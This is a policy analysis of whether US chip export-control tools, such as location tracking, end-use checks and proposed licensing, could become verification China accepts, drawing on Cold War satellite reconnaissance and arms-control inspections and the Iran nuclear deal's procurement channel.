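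The Chinese government was already discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed people, reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. They advised most strongly against state or private companies using H20s for government or national security work. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report relayed by DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, so it had apparently expected good sales.

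### Few orders for a better chip

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 to China. After a few months of uncertainty from Beijing, Nvidia confirmed an order and restarted production, according to Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).

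Most of those chips do not seem to have reached China. In August 2026 Nvidia told American regulators that it had sold only a small number because the Chinese government restricted sales, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was then close to zero, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* noted. China had brought Nvidia $17 billion, or 13% of its sales, in the financial year ending in January 2025.

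Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar account in November, describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No American law yet required trackers in exported chips, so tracking can't fully explain Beijing's restrictions on the H200.

Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that foreign cloud firms would have to use its tracking software, perhaps because China was buying so few of the chips. Earlier that month, American officials alleged that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, replied that Washington should stop inventing spy stories as a pretext for a "technological blockade", according to The Straits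 Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*.

### Real motives and pretexts

China's public complaint about the H20 was that the United States could spy on users through the chip or shut it down. Beijing might also resent checks that the United States doesn't apply to itself, fear that accepting them would legitimise the embargo, or want to protect Chinese chipmakers. An agreement could address some of these motives but not others, so it matters which are real.

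If Beijing really fears spying, it should say what data are at risk, hold other foreign chips to the same standard, and drop its objection when a chip passes. The fear would look like a pretext if officials never said what proof they would accept, or kept discouraging purchases after a chip passed. The evidence so far is mixed. Beijing discouraged purchases most strongly for government and security work, where spying would do the most harm. But Yuyuan Tantian also complained that the H20 was outdated and bad for the environment, which are objections unrelated to spying.

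The timing doesn't settle Beijing's motive either. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came two weeks after Washington lifted its ban and days after trade talks in Stockholm, so Beijing may have wanted to discourage buyers or gain a bargaining chip. But the summons also came about a week after the AI Action Plan, which gave the CAC a new reason to worry about tracking.

China's fear of remote shutdown is easy to believe. Washington blocked the H20 in April and allowed it again in July, so a Chinese company could reasonably worry that chips with an off-switch would be disabled in a crisis. American allies have had similar worries. According to CSIS, Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because its embedded software might give Washington some control over it. If remote shutdown is Beijing's real concern, Beijing should object much more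 to an off-switch than to a timing check, and should accept chips once its own engineers have confirmed that nobody can stop them remotely. If it refused those chips as well, the concern would look like an excuse. The CAC named tracking and shutdown together, so its statement doesn't show which worried it more.

One complaint about these tools is that they are one-sided. Nvidia's tracking rule, for example, covers only foreign cloud firms. Washington could test this complaint by offering to let China measure how long chips in a few American data centres take to reply, in exchange for the same access in China. If Beijing accepted, that would show one-sidedness had been a real obstacle, whereas new reasons to refuse would mean it probably hadn't been. Nobody seems to have made such an offer.

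Beijing also seems to care about how the arrangement would look. A Chinese official who accepted a tracker designed to keep chips out of China would seem to be accepting the embargo too. Mao's "blockade" remark fits this, as does the commerce ministry's flat denial, reported by Geopolitechs, that Washington had lifted the H20 ban at China's request. If appearances are the main problem, Beijing should be willing to accept the same check under a joint name and a joint legal basis. It has already done something similar by describing American end-use visits as cooperation.

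Governments rarely admit that they want to protect their own manufacturers, so that motive may lie behind China's other complaints. The clearest sign would be restrictions that tightened as Huawei's output grew and eased when Huawei ran short, whatever the security findings. The H200 restrictions already suggest protection, because Beijing held sales down even though large purchases would, by the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, have given China more computing power than it could soon make itself. Micron's case also suggests it, because the company failed its review two years before any of the tracking bills. According to CSIS, Beijing has also used earlier American controls to justify large investments in the domestic chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

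But a government that feared losing access to American chips would also build up its own industry. It may therefore be hard to tell protectionism from fear that the chips could be disabled, and both motives could be real.

If Beijing mainly wants to protect its chipmakers, redesigning the trackers won't persuade it to buy many American chips. An agreement could still include equivalent checks on Huawei's chips, and Huawei would lose few sales as a result. Beijing's fears of being spied on or having its chips disabled would then matter more, because the checks would cover the chips China relies on most.

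### Locating, observing and stopping a chip

The backdoor charge mixes up locating a chip, observing its work and stopping it, which are three different powers an outsider might have. A backdoor is by definition concealed, so a tracker that everyone knows about isn't one. A buyer will still want to know which of these powers the tracker gives, and to whom.

| Tool or plan | Locate the chip? | Observe its work? | Stop it? |
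|---|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Roughly | No | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Roughly | Partly, from readings of performance and condition | No |
| Customer screening | Yes, since the provider knows where its chips are | Partly, from chip-hours and other usage records | The provider can cut off a customer |
| End-use check | Yes, on the day of the visit | Only what the inspector sees or staff disclose | No, though BIS can block future purchases |
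| Chip Security Act | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Foster's planned licences | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, by withholding a licence |

Supporters of the Chip Security Act distinguish locating a chip from monitoring or disabling it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that timing software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles but could not reveal which models it was training or what data it was processing. The software could not slow or stop the chip, and the chip's owner would control the software. The group contrasts the software with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a government backdoor that would have let law enforcement read private communications. The government abandoned the Clipper Chip after a fierce backlash.

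That is a good answer for a bare timing check, which needs only a signature and a clock, but it is less convincing for Fleet Intelligence. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the software measures computing performance and uses communication delays to estimate location. Tang and colleagues' work on the MIT cluster suggests that such detailed readings can reveal what sort of model a chip is training. The Action Fund acknowledges that power readings could reveal a company's training schedule. It argues that the industry already collects them for its own purposes, but a Chinese company might object more to sending the data to an American company than to collecting them.

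The Action Fund also sees an advantage in being able to add location checks through a software update, without changing the hardware. This could be a drawback for a Chinese regulator, whose engineers would have to examine every version because a later update might add something else. Critics cited by CSIS also warn that a chip that regularly "calls home" gives hackers another way in.

There are signs that the tools could gradually become more intrusive. Nvidia's location software went from an optional update to a requirement for foreign cloud firms in less than a year. The original Chip Security Act also called for the Commerce and Defense Departments, in a second stage, to study further mechanisms, including throttling (slowing a chip down), and allowed them to make these compulsory within two years. A Chinese official might therefore reasonably doubt that an American tracker would continue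 to do nothing but track chips.

Foster now wants to revive the part of his plan that the Chip Security Act left out. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have operating licences and verify them before going online, according to Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Under the Chip Security Act, officials might learn that a chip had gone to Shenzhen, but it would keep working until someone found it and took it away. A licensing system would stop a chip without a valid licence from running, even if nobody knew where it was.

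The same system could also stop a chip that a Chinese company had bought legally. If licences expired, whoever issued them could shut down a data centre by not renewing them. It is unclear who would issue Foster's licences, whether they would expire, or whether chips in American data centres would need them. If Congress passed such a law and Nvidia sold licensed chips to China, the CAC's warning about remote shutdown would be much more accurate than it was for the H20.

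### Would Americans open their own data centres?

If the United States and China allowed checks on the same share of their chips, the United States would expose about seven times as much computing power as China, based on Epoch AI's estimates of where chips are.

No senior American official or large AI company appears to have said publicly whether Chinese inspectors could enter American data centres. The closest statements are discouraging, but they are only indirect evidence because they concern chips going to China, not inspections. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its December 2026 hearing on Nvidia by saying that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat,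 said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, but also that she hadn't met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States. A senator can therefore support limits on AI and still be wary of giving China any access.

That autumn, Bessent said that keeping American labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn how the labs stay ahead. The allegations of spying at Nvidia would add to that worry, although China calls them groundless. American security agencies would probably insist on vetting every Chinese inspector and restricting what they could see, much as the Chinese ministry has done with American officers.

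American companies have been clearer about on-chip controls than about inspections. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and Transformer reports that the company treats worries about tracking and backdoors as one problem, a loss of trust among foreign customers. In July 2026 Nvidia told investors that the bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business". By the end of November the company had nevertheless accepted tracking for foreign cloud firms and said it was open to limits on sales to American adversaries, but it had not accepted an off-switch.

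Locating chips in American data centres would not be a serious technical obstacle. Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security reasons, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. A company that does this for itself could share some of the results if it had a reason to and the government allowed it.

Americans have also rejected hardware that gave their own government access. The Clipper Chip failed because security experts and privacy advocates thought a government key would weaken encryption for everyone. A device partly under Beijing's control would presumably be even less popular. But the Clipper Chip would have affected ordinary people's private communications, while an agreement on AI computing could focus on a fairly small number of very large data centres.

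American companies already expect their customers to accept inspections. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). By the same standard, China could treat an American company's refusal to admit inspectors as a sign that it was hiding chips.

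The United States would probably find it easiest to let China locate American chips, since satellites can already see the largest data centres. Letting China see what the chips are doing would be harder, because it might expose the labs' methods. Giving China a say in whether the chips could run would be hardest. China would probably rank the three concessions in the same order.

### What China says about checking limits

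Chinese officials have talked about dialogue on AI but appear to have said little publicly about verifying limits on it. After President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would set up a China-US AI Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. The article mentions neither a cap on computing nor any way to verify one.

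The experts quoted in the article, speaking in Washington, expected modest progress. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on safety that would not immediately require binding restraints on both sides. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the countries could start by sharing limited information about incidents, and stressed that official talks mattered because they showed approval from the top in Beijing.

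Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He did not mention any way for either country to check that the other was complying.

Beijing has made no clear statements on verification, but the CAC's handling of Nvidia's H20 chip is some guide to what it might demand. The regulator didn't accept Nvidia's word about what was inside the chip, and People's Daily called for convincing proof. Under an agreement, China would probably ask for the same proof about any American-designed device in a Chinese data centre, and American officials would want it from Huawei. Beijing has never said publicly what proof would have been enough for the H20.

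## How did Cold War spying become accepted arms-control verification?

The Soviet Union accused the United States of hiding espionage behind a security measure decades before China did. It made the charge against American aircraft in the 1950s and against American satellites in the early 1960s, when it asked the United Nations to condemn spying from space. In 1972 it signed two agreements that protected spy satellites as a means of verification, although neither country had given its satellites to a joint body or stopped using them to spy.

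### Open Skies and the U-2

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He presented the idea, known as Open Skies, as a protection against surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed it as a way of spying. Soviet leaders had a particular reason to dislike foreign reconnaissance, because German flights had helped the Luftwaffe prepare its devastating attack on the Soviet air force in June 1941, according to War on the Rocks. Moscow would also have given up more secrecy than Washington, because much of what Soviet photographs might have shown about America was already public.

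Khrushchev was right that Washington wanted to spy. Eisenhower had already approved the U-2, a plane that could fly too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and from 1956 it photographed the Soviet Union without permission. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot one down. Washington claimed it was a weather plane until Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Gary Powers, alive. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and the United States stopped flying over Soviet territory.

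Satellites took over from the U-2 almost at once. In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a satellite that dropped its photographs to Earth in a capsule. According to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), that one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights. The pictures showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but often not their technical details.

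A country controls the air above its territory, so the U-2 flights had plainly broken the law, but countries had not agreed on a similar rule for satellites in orbit. The Soviet Union's Sputnik had crossed other countries in 1957 without their permission, and many lawyers argued that the lack of protest had made free passage a custom.

### The Soviet campaign at the UN

That same August, American intelligence analysts tried to predict Moscow's reaction to the satellites. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, they judged that the Soviet Union could not destroy a satellite before 1963, and even then only after it had made several orbits. In the meantime it could protest or keep quiet. The analysts thought it would probably keep quiet if Washington did not admit to the satellites, but would campaign hard against a programme that Washington openly defended, because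 Soviet prestige would then be at stake.

The Kennedy administration made the whole military space programme secret. Some insiders thought this was a mistake. Richard Leghorn, whose company made the camera for the Corona reconnaissance satellites, had argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which he thought was the worst way to present them.

Moscow still campaigned against spy satellites. On 10 September 1962 it submitted a draft declaration on space to a UN committee, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). An American memo reproduced in CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019) records that the declaration raised a ban on reconnaissance satellites, and that the Americans had carefully worded their own proposals to leave their satellites unaffected. A Soviet draft of April 1963 called collecting intelligence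 by satellite "incompatible with the objectives of mankind" in space, according to the newspaper report *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (Papers Past).

*Reconnaissance Satellites* (Soraghan, 1967) compares the Soviet and American legal arguments. Soviet lawyers argued that satellite reconnaissance was military and therefore not a "peaceful" use of space, and that gathering strategic information about a country was espionage wherever the observer was. American lawyers replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, that satellites flew too high to be in any country's sovereign territory, and that an open society had a right to offset the advantage that secrecy gave a closed one.

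The Soviet case against spy satellites became awkward once Moscow had them too. Both countries had them by 1962, according to War on the Rocks. The Soviet Union was still asking for a ban in April 1963, so War on the Rocks goes too far in saying that neither country protested much about the other's satellites. Moscow gave way that autumn, when it accepted space principles that did not mention reconnaissance. The UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 13 December as the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963).

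American officials discussed the change a month later in a CIA memo, *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964). They thought Moscow had relaxed its position without abandoning it. Soviet press attacks on the satellites had dwindled over the previous 18 months, and Khrushchev had told the Belgian politician Paul-Henri Spaak that the Soviet Union was photographing the United States and had offered to show him pictures. The officials concluded that Moscow would tolerate American satellites for the moment, partly because it had no practical way to stop them and probably also because it was flying its own.

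For the rest of the decade, each government knew what the other was doing, but neither said so officially. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not mention reconnaissance either. Soraghan suspected that the two powers had worded it so that they could sign without settling the argument. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, came closest to an admission in July 1966. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Brezhnev's Reference to Reconnaissance Satellites* (1966) records that he mocked stories about America's "all-seeing spy satellites" and said that only simpletons who did not know what satellites the Soviet Union had would believe them. That office ran the American satellites, and its existence was secret at the time.

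### What the 1972 agreements protected

In November 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. Negotiators wanted limits that each country could check without entering the other's territory, and spy satellites made this look possible. In 1968 American analysts had stated flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they were confident that Corona satellites would have photographed them.

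On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, contains three commitments:

- Each side checks the other with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with international law.
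- Each side promises "not to interfere" with the other's means when they operate in that way.
- Each side promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

The Interim Agreement repeats these commitments almost word for word (copy from The Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Neither agreement uses the word "satellite", but "national technical means" was a euphemism that covered satellites as well as ground stations, ships and aircraft (*Arms control and satellites*, The Space Review). The reference to international law probably excluded flights like the U-2's, since flying over another country without permission was still illegal.

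The ban on concealment did not require either country to change its existing methods of construction, assembly or overhaul. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue, but a new roof over a missile site after 1972 would be suspicious.

The two governments never fully agreed on which monitoring was lawful. American negotiators had planned to state for the record that existing practices could continue, and the Soviet delegation had agreed to stay silent. In February 1972 the Soviet delegation said it would instead respond that Article XII was sufficient. American agencies then argued about whether to make a statement at all. An officer at the reconnaissance office warned that without one, Moscow might later challenge the satellites or American listening posts in other countries.

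The agreements gave the reconnaissance office more work and a stronger case for funding. The Nixon administration cancelled Hexagon, a new satellite for photographing large areas, in the spring of 1969, but reversed the decision after intelligence officials pointed out that the American SALT proposals depended on Hexagon's pictures. In the worst case, the office expected monitoring an agreement to require six Hexagon launches a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million.

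### How the commission handled doubts

A photograph may show that something has changed without showing why. The agreements therefore set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met privately at least twice a year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the commission dealt with ambiguous situations, complaints about compliance, and procedures for destroying weapons. American intelligence officials reported anything suspicious to a working group, and the president decided whether to raise it.

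The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. An early dispute began in 1973, when the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a different design at its missile fields. The Americans asked about them, and the Soviet side said they were for launch-control equipment. The United States kept watching, decided that later intelligence supported the explanation, and closed the matter in 1977. The State Department described the case in *Compliance with SALT I Agreements* (1979), which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed.

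American crews had been putting shelters over missile silos while modernising them, and Moscow also complained, because it could no longer see what was underneath. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it eventually used smaller ones. Because the talks were private, it could do this without appearing to back down.

The commission worked less well when a government had something to hide, because it could not make that government tell the truth. In 1983 American satellites found a large, undeclared radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border, where the ABM Treaty banned radars for warning of missile attack. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

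### Secrecy, missile signals and inspectors

The US government did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978, six years after agreeing to rely on them for verification. Officials had considered more open arrangements. In 1964 Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the American arms control agency, suggested an international organisation that would store photographs from both countries and perhaps interpret them. The CIA objected, and a committee set aside the idea of approaching Khrushchev about the American satellites. In 1969 NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite that would only check compliance. Other officials rejected that too, so both countries continued to verify arms agreements with their secret intelligence equipment.

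Secrecy made it harder to tell senators and the public how well verification worked, and some people who did know were too optimistic. The reconnaissance office repeatedly tried to lower negotiators' expectations. One problem was missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, because a silo looked much the same from above whether its missile had one warhead or ten. A ban on testing these missiles might have helped, but the test missiles released several objects in space, as American satellites did when they dropped film capsules. The office tried and failed to write a definition that included the missiles but excluded the satellites, and SALT I did not cover multiple warheads.

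Test flights could reveal more. A missile being tested radios measurements such as speed and fuel use to its engineers. American listening posts and satellites intercepted these signals, called telemetry, and analysts used them to work out how the missile performed. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry, which the Americans argued was concealment. Moscow could answer that it had never promised to broadcast its test data in a form the Americans could read. The Americans also found it hard to specify which signals they needed, because that would have revealed which ones they could intercept.

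The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, which left the two governments to argue about what counted as impeding. The US Senate never approved the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reports that critics were already accusing Moscow of stretching or breaking SALT I and of developing ways to hamper American monitoring. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the encryption rule too.

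Satellites were even less suited to verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, many of them on mobile launchers that crews could hide in a shed or a forest. The Soviet Union now accepted on-site inspections, which it had refused for decades. American inspectors counted missiles at Soviet bases, watched them being destroyed and could return at short notice, and Soviet inspectors did the same at American bases. Each country could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's factories for up to 13 years. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one.

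The United States also had second thoughts about inspections. Early in the negotiations it had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but when Moscow became willing to agree, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors might ask to enter American weapons plants and intelligence sites. The final treaty limited visits to agreed locations.

### Why Moscow accepted the satellites

The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union had satellites of its own to protect. The timing fits fairly well, since Moscow dropped its demand for a ban on spy satellites after a year or so of taking its own photographs. The Soviet delegation also indicated during the 1970 talks that it wanted to protect its satellites. But Moscow was still asking for a ban after its first successful flights, so having the technology did not change its policy at once.

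A wish to protect its own satellites explains why Moscow left American ones alone in 1972 better than an inability to stop them does. Moscow could not stop American satellites in 1963, but that was less true by 1972. It had tested an anti-satellite weapon in October 1970, less than two years before it promised not to interfere with American satellites, so by then it was presumably choosing to leave them alone.

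The satellites also revealed only some of what Moscow wanted to hide. Analysts could use them to count silos and submarines but could rarely tell what was inside a missile, and the 1972 agreements mostly limited things that analysts could count. This probably made the agreements easier to accept. When American analysts could learn more from telemetry, the Soviet Union began encrypting it.

Satellites also benefited Moscow because they replaced the foreign inspectors that Washington had long wanted to send. Moscow could limit American missile defences without letting Americans into its bases. According to the 1964 memo, photographs from space already gave the United States roughly the coverage that Eisenhower had asked for in 1955, although other kinds of checking were still needed.

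Historians differ over how much the two governments intended this result. Steinberg's *Satellite Reconnaissance* (1983) treats it as the product of informal bargaining, in which governments reach an understanding through what they do and leave unsaid. John Lewis Gaddis's *The Long Peace* (1987) describes a "reconnaissance satellite regime" that helped to keep relations between the superpowers stable. According to the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman has used declassified records to show that the satellites were also part of an American effort to gain a military advantage, which encouraged the development of anti-satellite weapons. Gaddis's and Bateman's accounts can both be right, because the agreements protected the satellites from interference but did not limit what their owners did with the pictures.

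The evidence about Soviet motives is weaker than the number of documents suggests, because most of the declassified records are American and contain guesses about what Moscow was thinking. The 1960 estimate was wrong about the protest campaign, so the later guesses deserve some caution.

### How well does the case fit chip tools?

Moscow accepted verification by satellites that the United States had built, and still used, for spying. China might therefore accept verification by a tool that the United States first built to deny it chips. But the satellites differed from chip tools in ways that made them easier to accept.

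| | Spy satellites in 1972 | Chip denial tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the equipment? | In orbit, outside the other country | In the buyer's chips, a cloud firm's records or the buyer's building |
| Who has it? | Both countries | The United States and its companies |
| Can the other country refuse it? | Only by hiding from it or attacking it | Yes, by not buying the chips or by blocking visits |
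| What else can the owner do with it? | Plan military attacks | Decide whom to cut off from chips |

The second row is probably the most important. By the time Moscow stopped objecting to spy satellites, a ban would have meant giving up its own. China would lose nothing comparable if Nvidia's tracking disappeared, because it has no such system for chips in the United States. Tracking would also require Beijing to do something, whereas Moscow mainly had to stop complaining about satellites. China can also restrict purchases of the chips, as it does with the H20 and H200, an option Khrushchev did not have with satellites.

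Even now, the 1972 wording would suit satellites better than chip tools. The United States and China could promise not to disguise large data centres or interfere with the satellites used to find them. This would require no access to each other's chips, though small sites would still go undetected. They could adapt the wording to timing checks by promising not to block or delay a chip's replies, but first they would have to agree on whose servers could send the requests.

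The INF inspections are a closer match for end-use checks and for any tool that reads data from inside a data centre. Each government had to admit the other's inspectors to agreed sites under the same rules. The two governments did not accept this until 1987, 15 years after the SALT agreements.

The nearest Cold War equivalent to the readings that Fleet Intelligence collects is missile telemetry, which also came from inside the other side's equipment. The two countries settled their dispute over telemetry in the 1991 START treaty, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty banned most encryption of test data and required each country to give the other recordings from its own missile tests.

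## How did sanctions-era monitoring become agreed verification in the Iran nuclear deal, and why did it break down?

The Soviet Union and the United States could each watch the other, but Iran's position was closer to China's under the chip controls. Other governments decided which goods Iran could buy, and it had no similar power over them. Yet in 2015 Iran agreed to let those governments review its purchases in return for a vote in the review and an end to most sanctions. The arrangement ran with all its members for a little over two years, until the United States left.

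### Bans and investigators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to making them. Its ordinary inspections concentrate on sites a country has declared. In December 2003, after inspectors learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which also gives inspectors access to undeclared places. Iran followed the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, when it stopped because the agency's board voted to report it to the UN Security Council, so outside pressure at first reduced what inspectors could see.

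The Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. It demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, a process that raises the share of the isotope used in power stations and bombs. It also banned sales of goods that could help with enrichment, using lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. One list covers equipment made for nuclear work, and the other covers "dual-use" goods, such as carbon fibre and certain machine tools, that ordinary industry also needs. If a listed item was still legal to sell, the exporting country had to obtain the right to check where and how Iran used it.

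In 2010 the Council added a panel of up to eight experts to investigate breaches. When a government seized a suspicious cargo, the experts could examine the goods and shipping papers to try to identify the seller and the real buyer. Like the investigators who now trace smuggled chips, they did not need the buyer's consent.

### From a ban to a channel

Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) reached an interim deal in Geneva in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It let inspectors visit its enrichment plants daily and gave them some access to its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. In return it got limited sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments. The ban on nuclear goods stayed in place while the two sides negotiated.

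The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the earlier sanctions would end only when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken agreed steps, such as removing centrifuges. The agency confirmed this in January 2016.

The Procurement Channel then replaced the ban. Iran could buy goods on both lists if a joint body, on which Iran sat, reviewed each sale. The lists still came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and exporting countries still had to secure a right to check how Iran used the goods. The expert panel ended with the old sanctions. The negotiators adapted a tool for denying Iran goods largely by changing who made the decisions and replacing a default ban with case-by-case review, and they left much of the technical apparatus alone.

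China took part in this as one of the six powers, so it has experience turning sanctions into agreed checks. But it could not cite the deal as a legal precedent, because the Council stated that the terms applied only to Iran and set no precedent for other states.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a German company wanted to sell a listed machine tool to an Iranian carmaker. *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the rules, and *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) sets out the working procedures.

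1. Iran's industry ministry signs a certificate giving the machine's purpose and location. If the machine were for the nuclear programme, Iran's atomic energy organisation would sign instead.
2. The German government sends a proposal to the Security Council, naming the seller, the buyer, the goods and their intended use. It can supply the licence number and transport details later, but before shipment.
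3. An EU official forwards the proposal to the Procurement Working Group, which consists of Iran and the six powers. The IAEA also gets a copy if the goods are for the nuclear programme.
4. Each member has 20 working days to approve or refuse, and any member can ask for ten more. If nobody has refused after 30 days, the group recommends the sale.
5. A single refusal stops the sale unless two members ask for a review by the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit. The commission decides by consensus, so the country that refused can refuse again.
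6. The Security Council receives the recommendation and has five working days to pass a resolution rejecting it. Otherwise the recommendation stands.
7. After delivery, Iran has to let German officials check how the carmaker is using the machine. Germany can ask the Joint Commission for experts to help. If the goods were on the list of equipment made for nuclear work, the IAEA would have access to the site.

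Even with a review, the process should take no more than about 50 working days. An official could not block a sale by ignoring it, because silence counted as approval. By contrast, until 2022 the Chinese ministry could prevent a BIS check in China by not replying.

Despite its seat, Iran could not override the United States, which could block any sale alone. But Iran learned which countries had objected and could argue its case, whereas a Chinese company refused an American chip licence has no such forum. Members also had to keep each proposal's contents confidential, according to EEAS's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group*. This matters to companies that don't want rivals to know what they are buying.

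The weakest part was probably the last step, the end-use checks, because the procedures left Iran and each exporting country to agree on how they would work. A small exporter with no technical staff in Tehran might well have accepted minimal checks.

### What the channel recorded

Many officials expected a flood of proposals, according to *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, a 2018 analysis by the Washington Institute, a think tank. Iran's suppliers sent very few. They sent only one in the first half-year, and the sender later withdrew it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* counted 16 by mid-June 2017, including two for equipment that exhibitors wanted to show temporarily in Iran. The later totals come from the Washington Institute and from reports by two ambassadors who oversaw the channel for the Security Council: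 Pecsteen de Buytswerve's *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019) and Byrne Nason's *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2021).

| Total by | Proposals | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| June 2021 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The group approved about 71% of the proposals, and proposals took 50 calendar days on average. Only five countries ever submitted any. Submissions fell after the United States left in May 2018, from 37 in roughly two and a half years to 15 in the next three. The working group kept meeting and had met 99 times by May 2025, but it had nothing to review, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

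Most buyers were in ordinary industries such as cars, oil, medicine and construction. The Washington Institute found only one or two requests for the declared nuclear programme and thought it far-fetched that the programme had needed so little. The number was low partly because some work, such as rebuilding the Arak reactor, was exempt, and because banks were reluctant to finance any sale to Iran. The channel did stop at least one important purchase, when Britain blocked a Kazakh contract to supply 950 tons of uranium concentrate.

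But some sellers bypassed it. The United Arab Emirates told the UN in 2018 that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They included 40 tungsten segments, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, which measures what a material is made of. Iran's ambassador replied that exporting countries were responsible for seeking approval, a rule Iran had insisted on in the negotiations, according to the Washington Institute.

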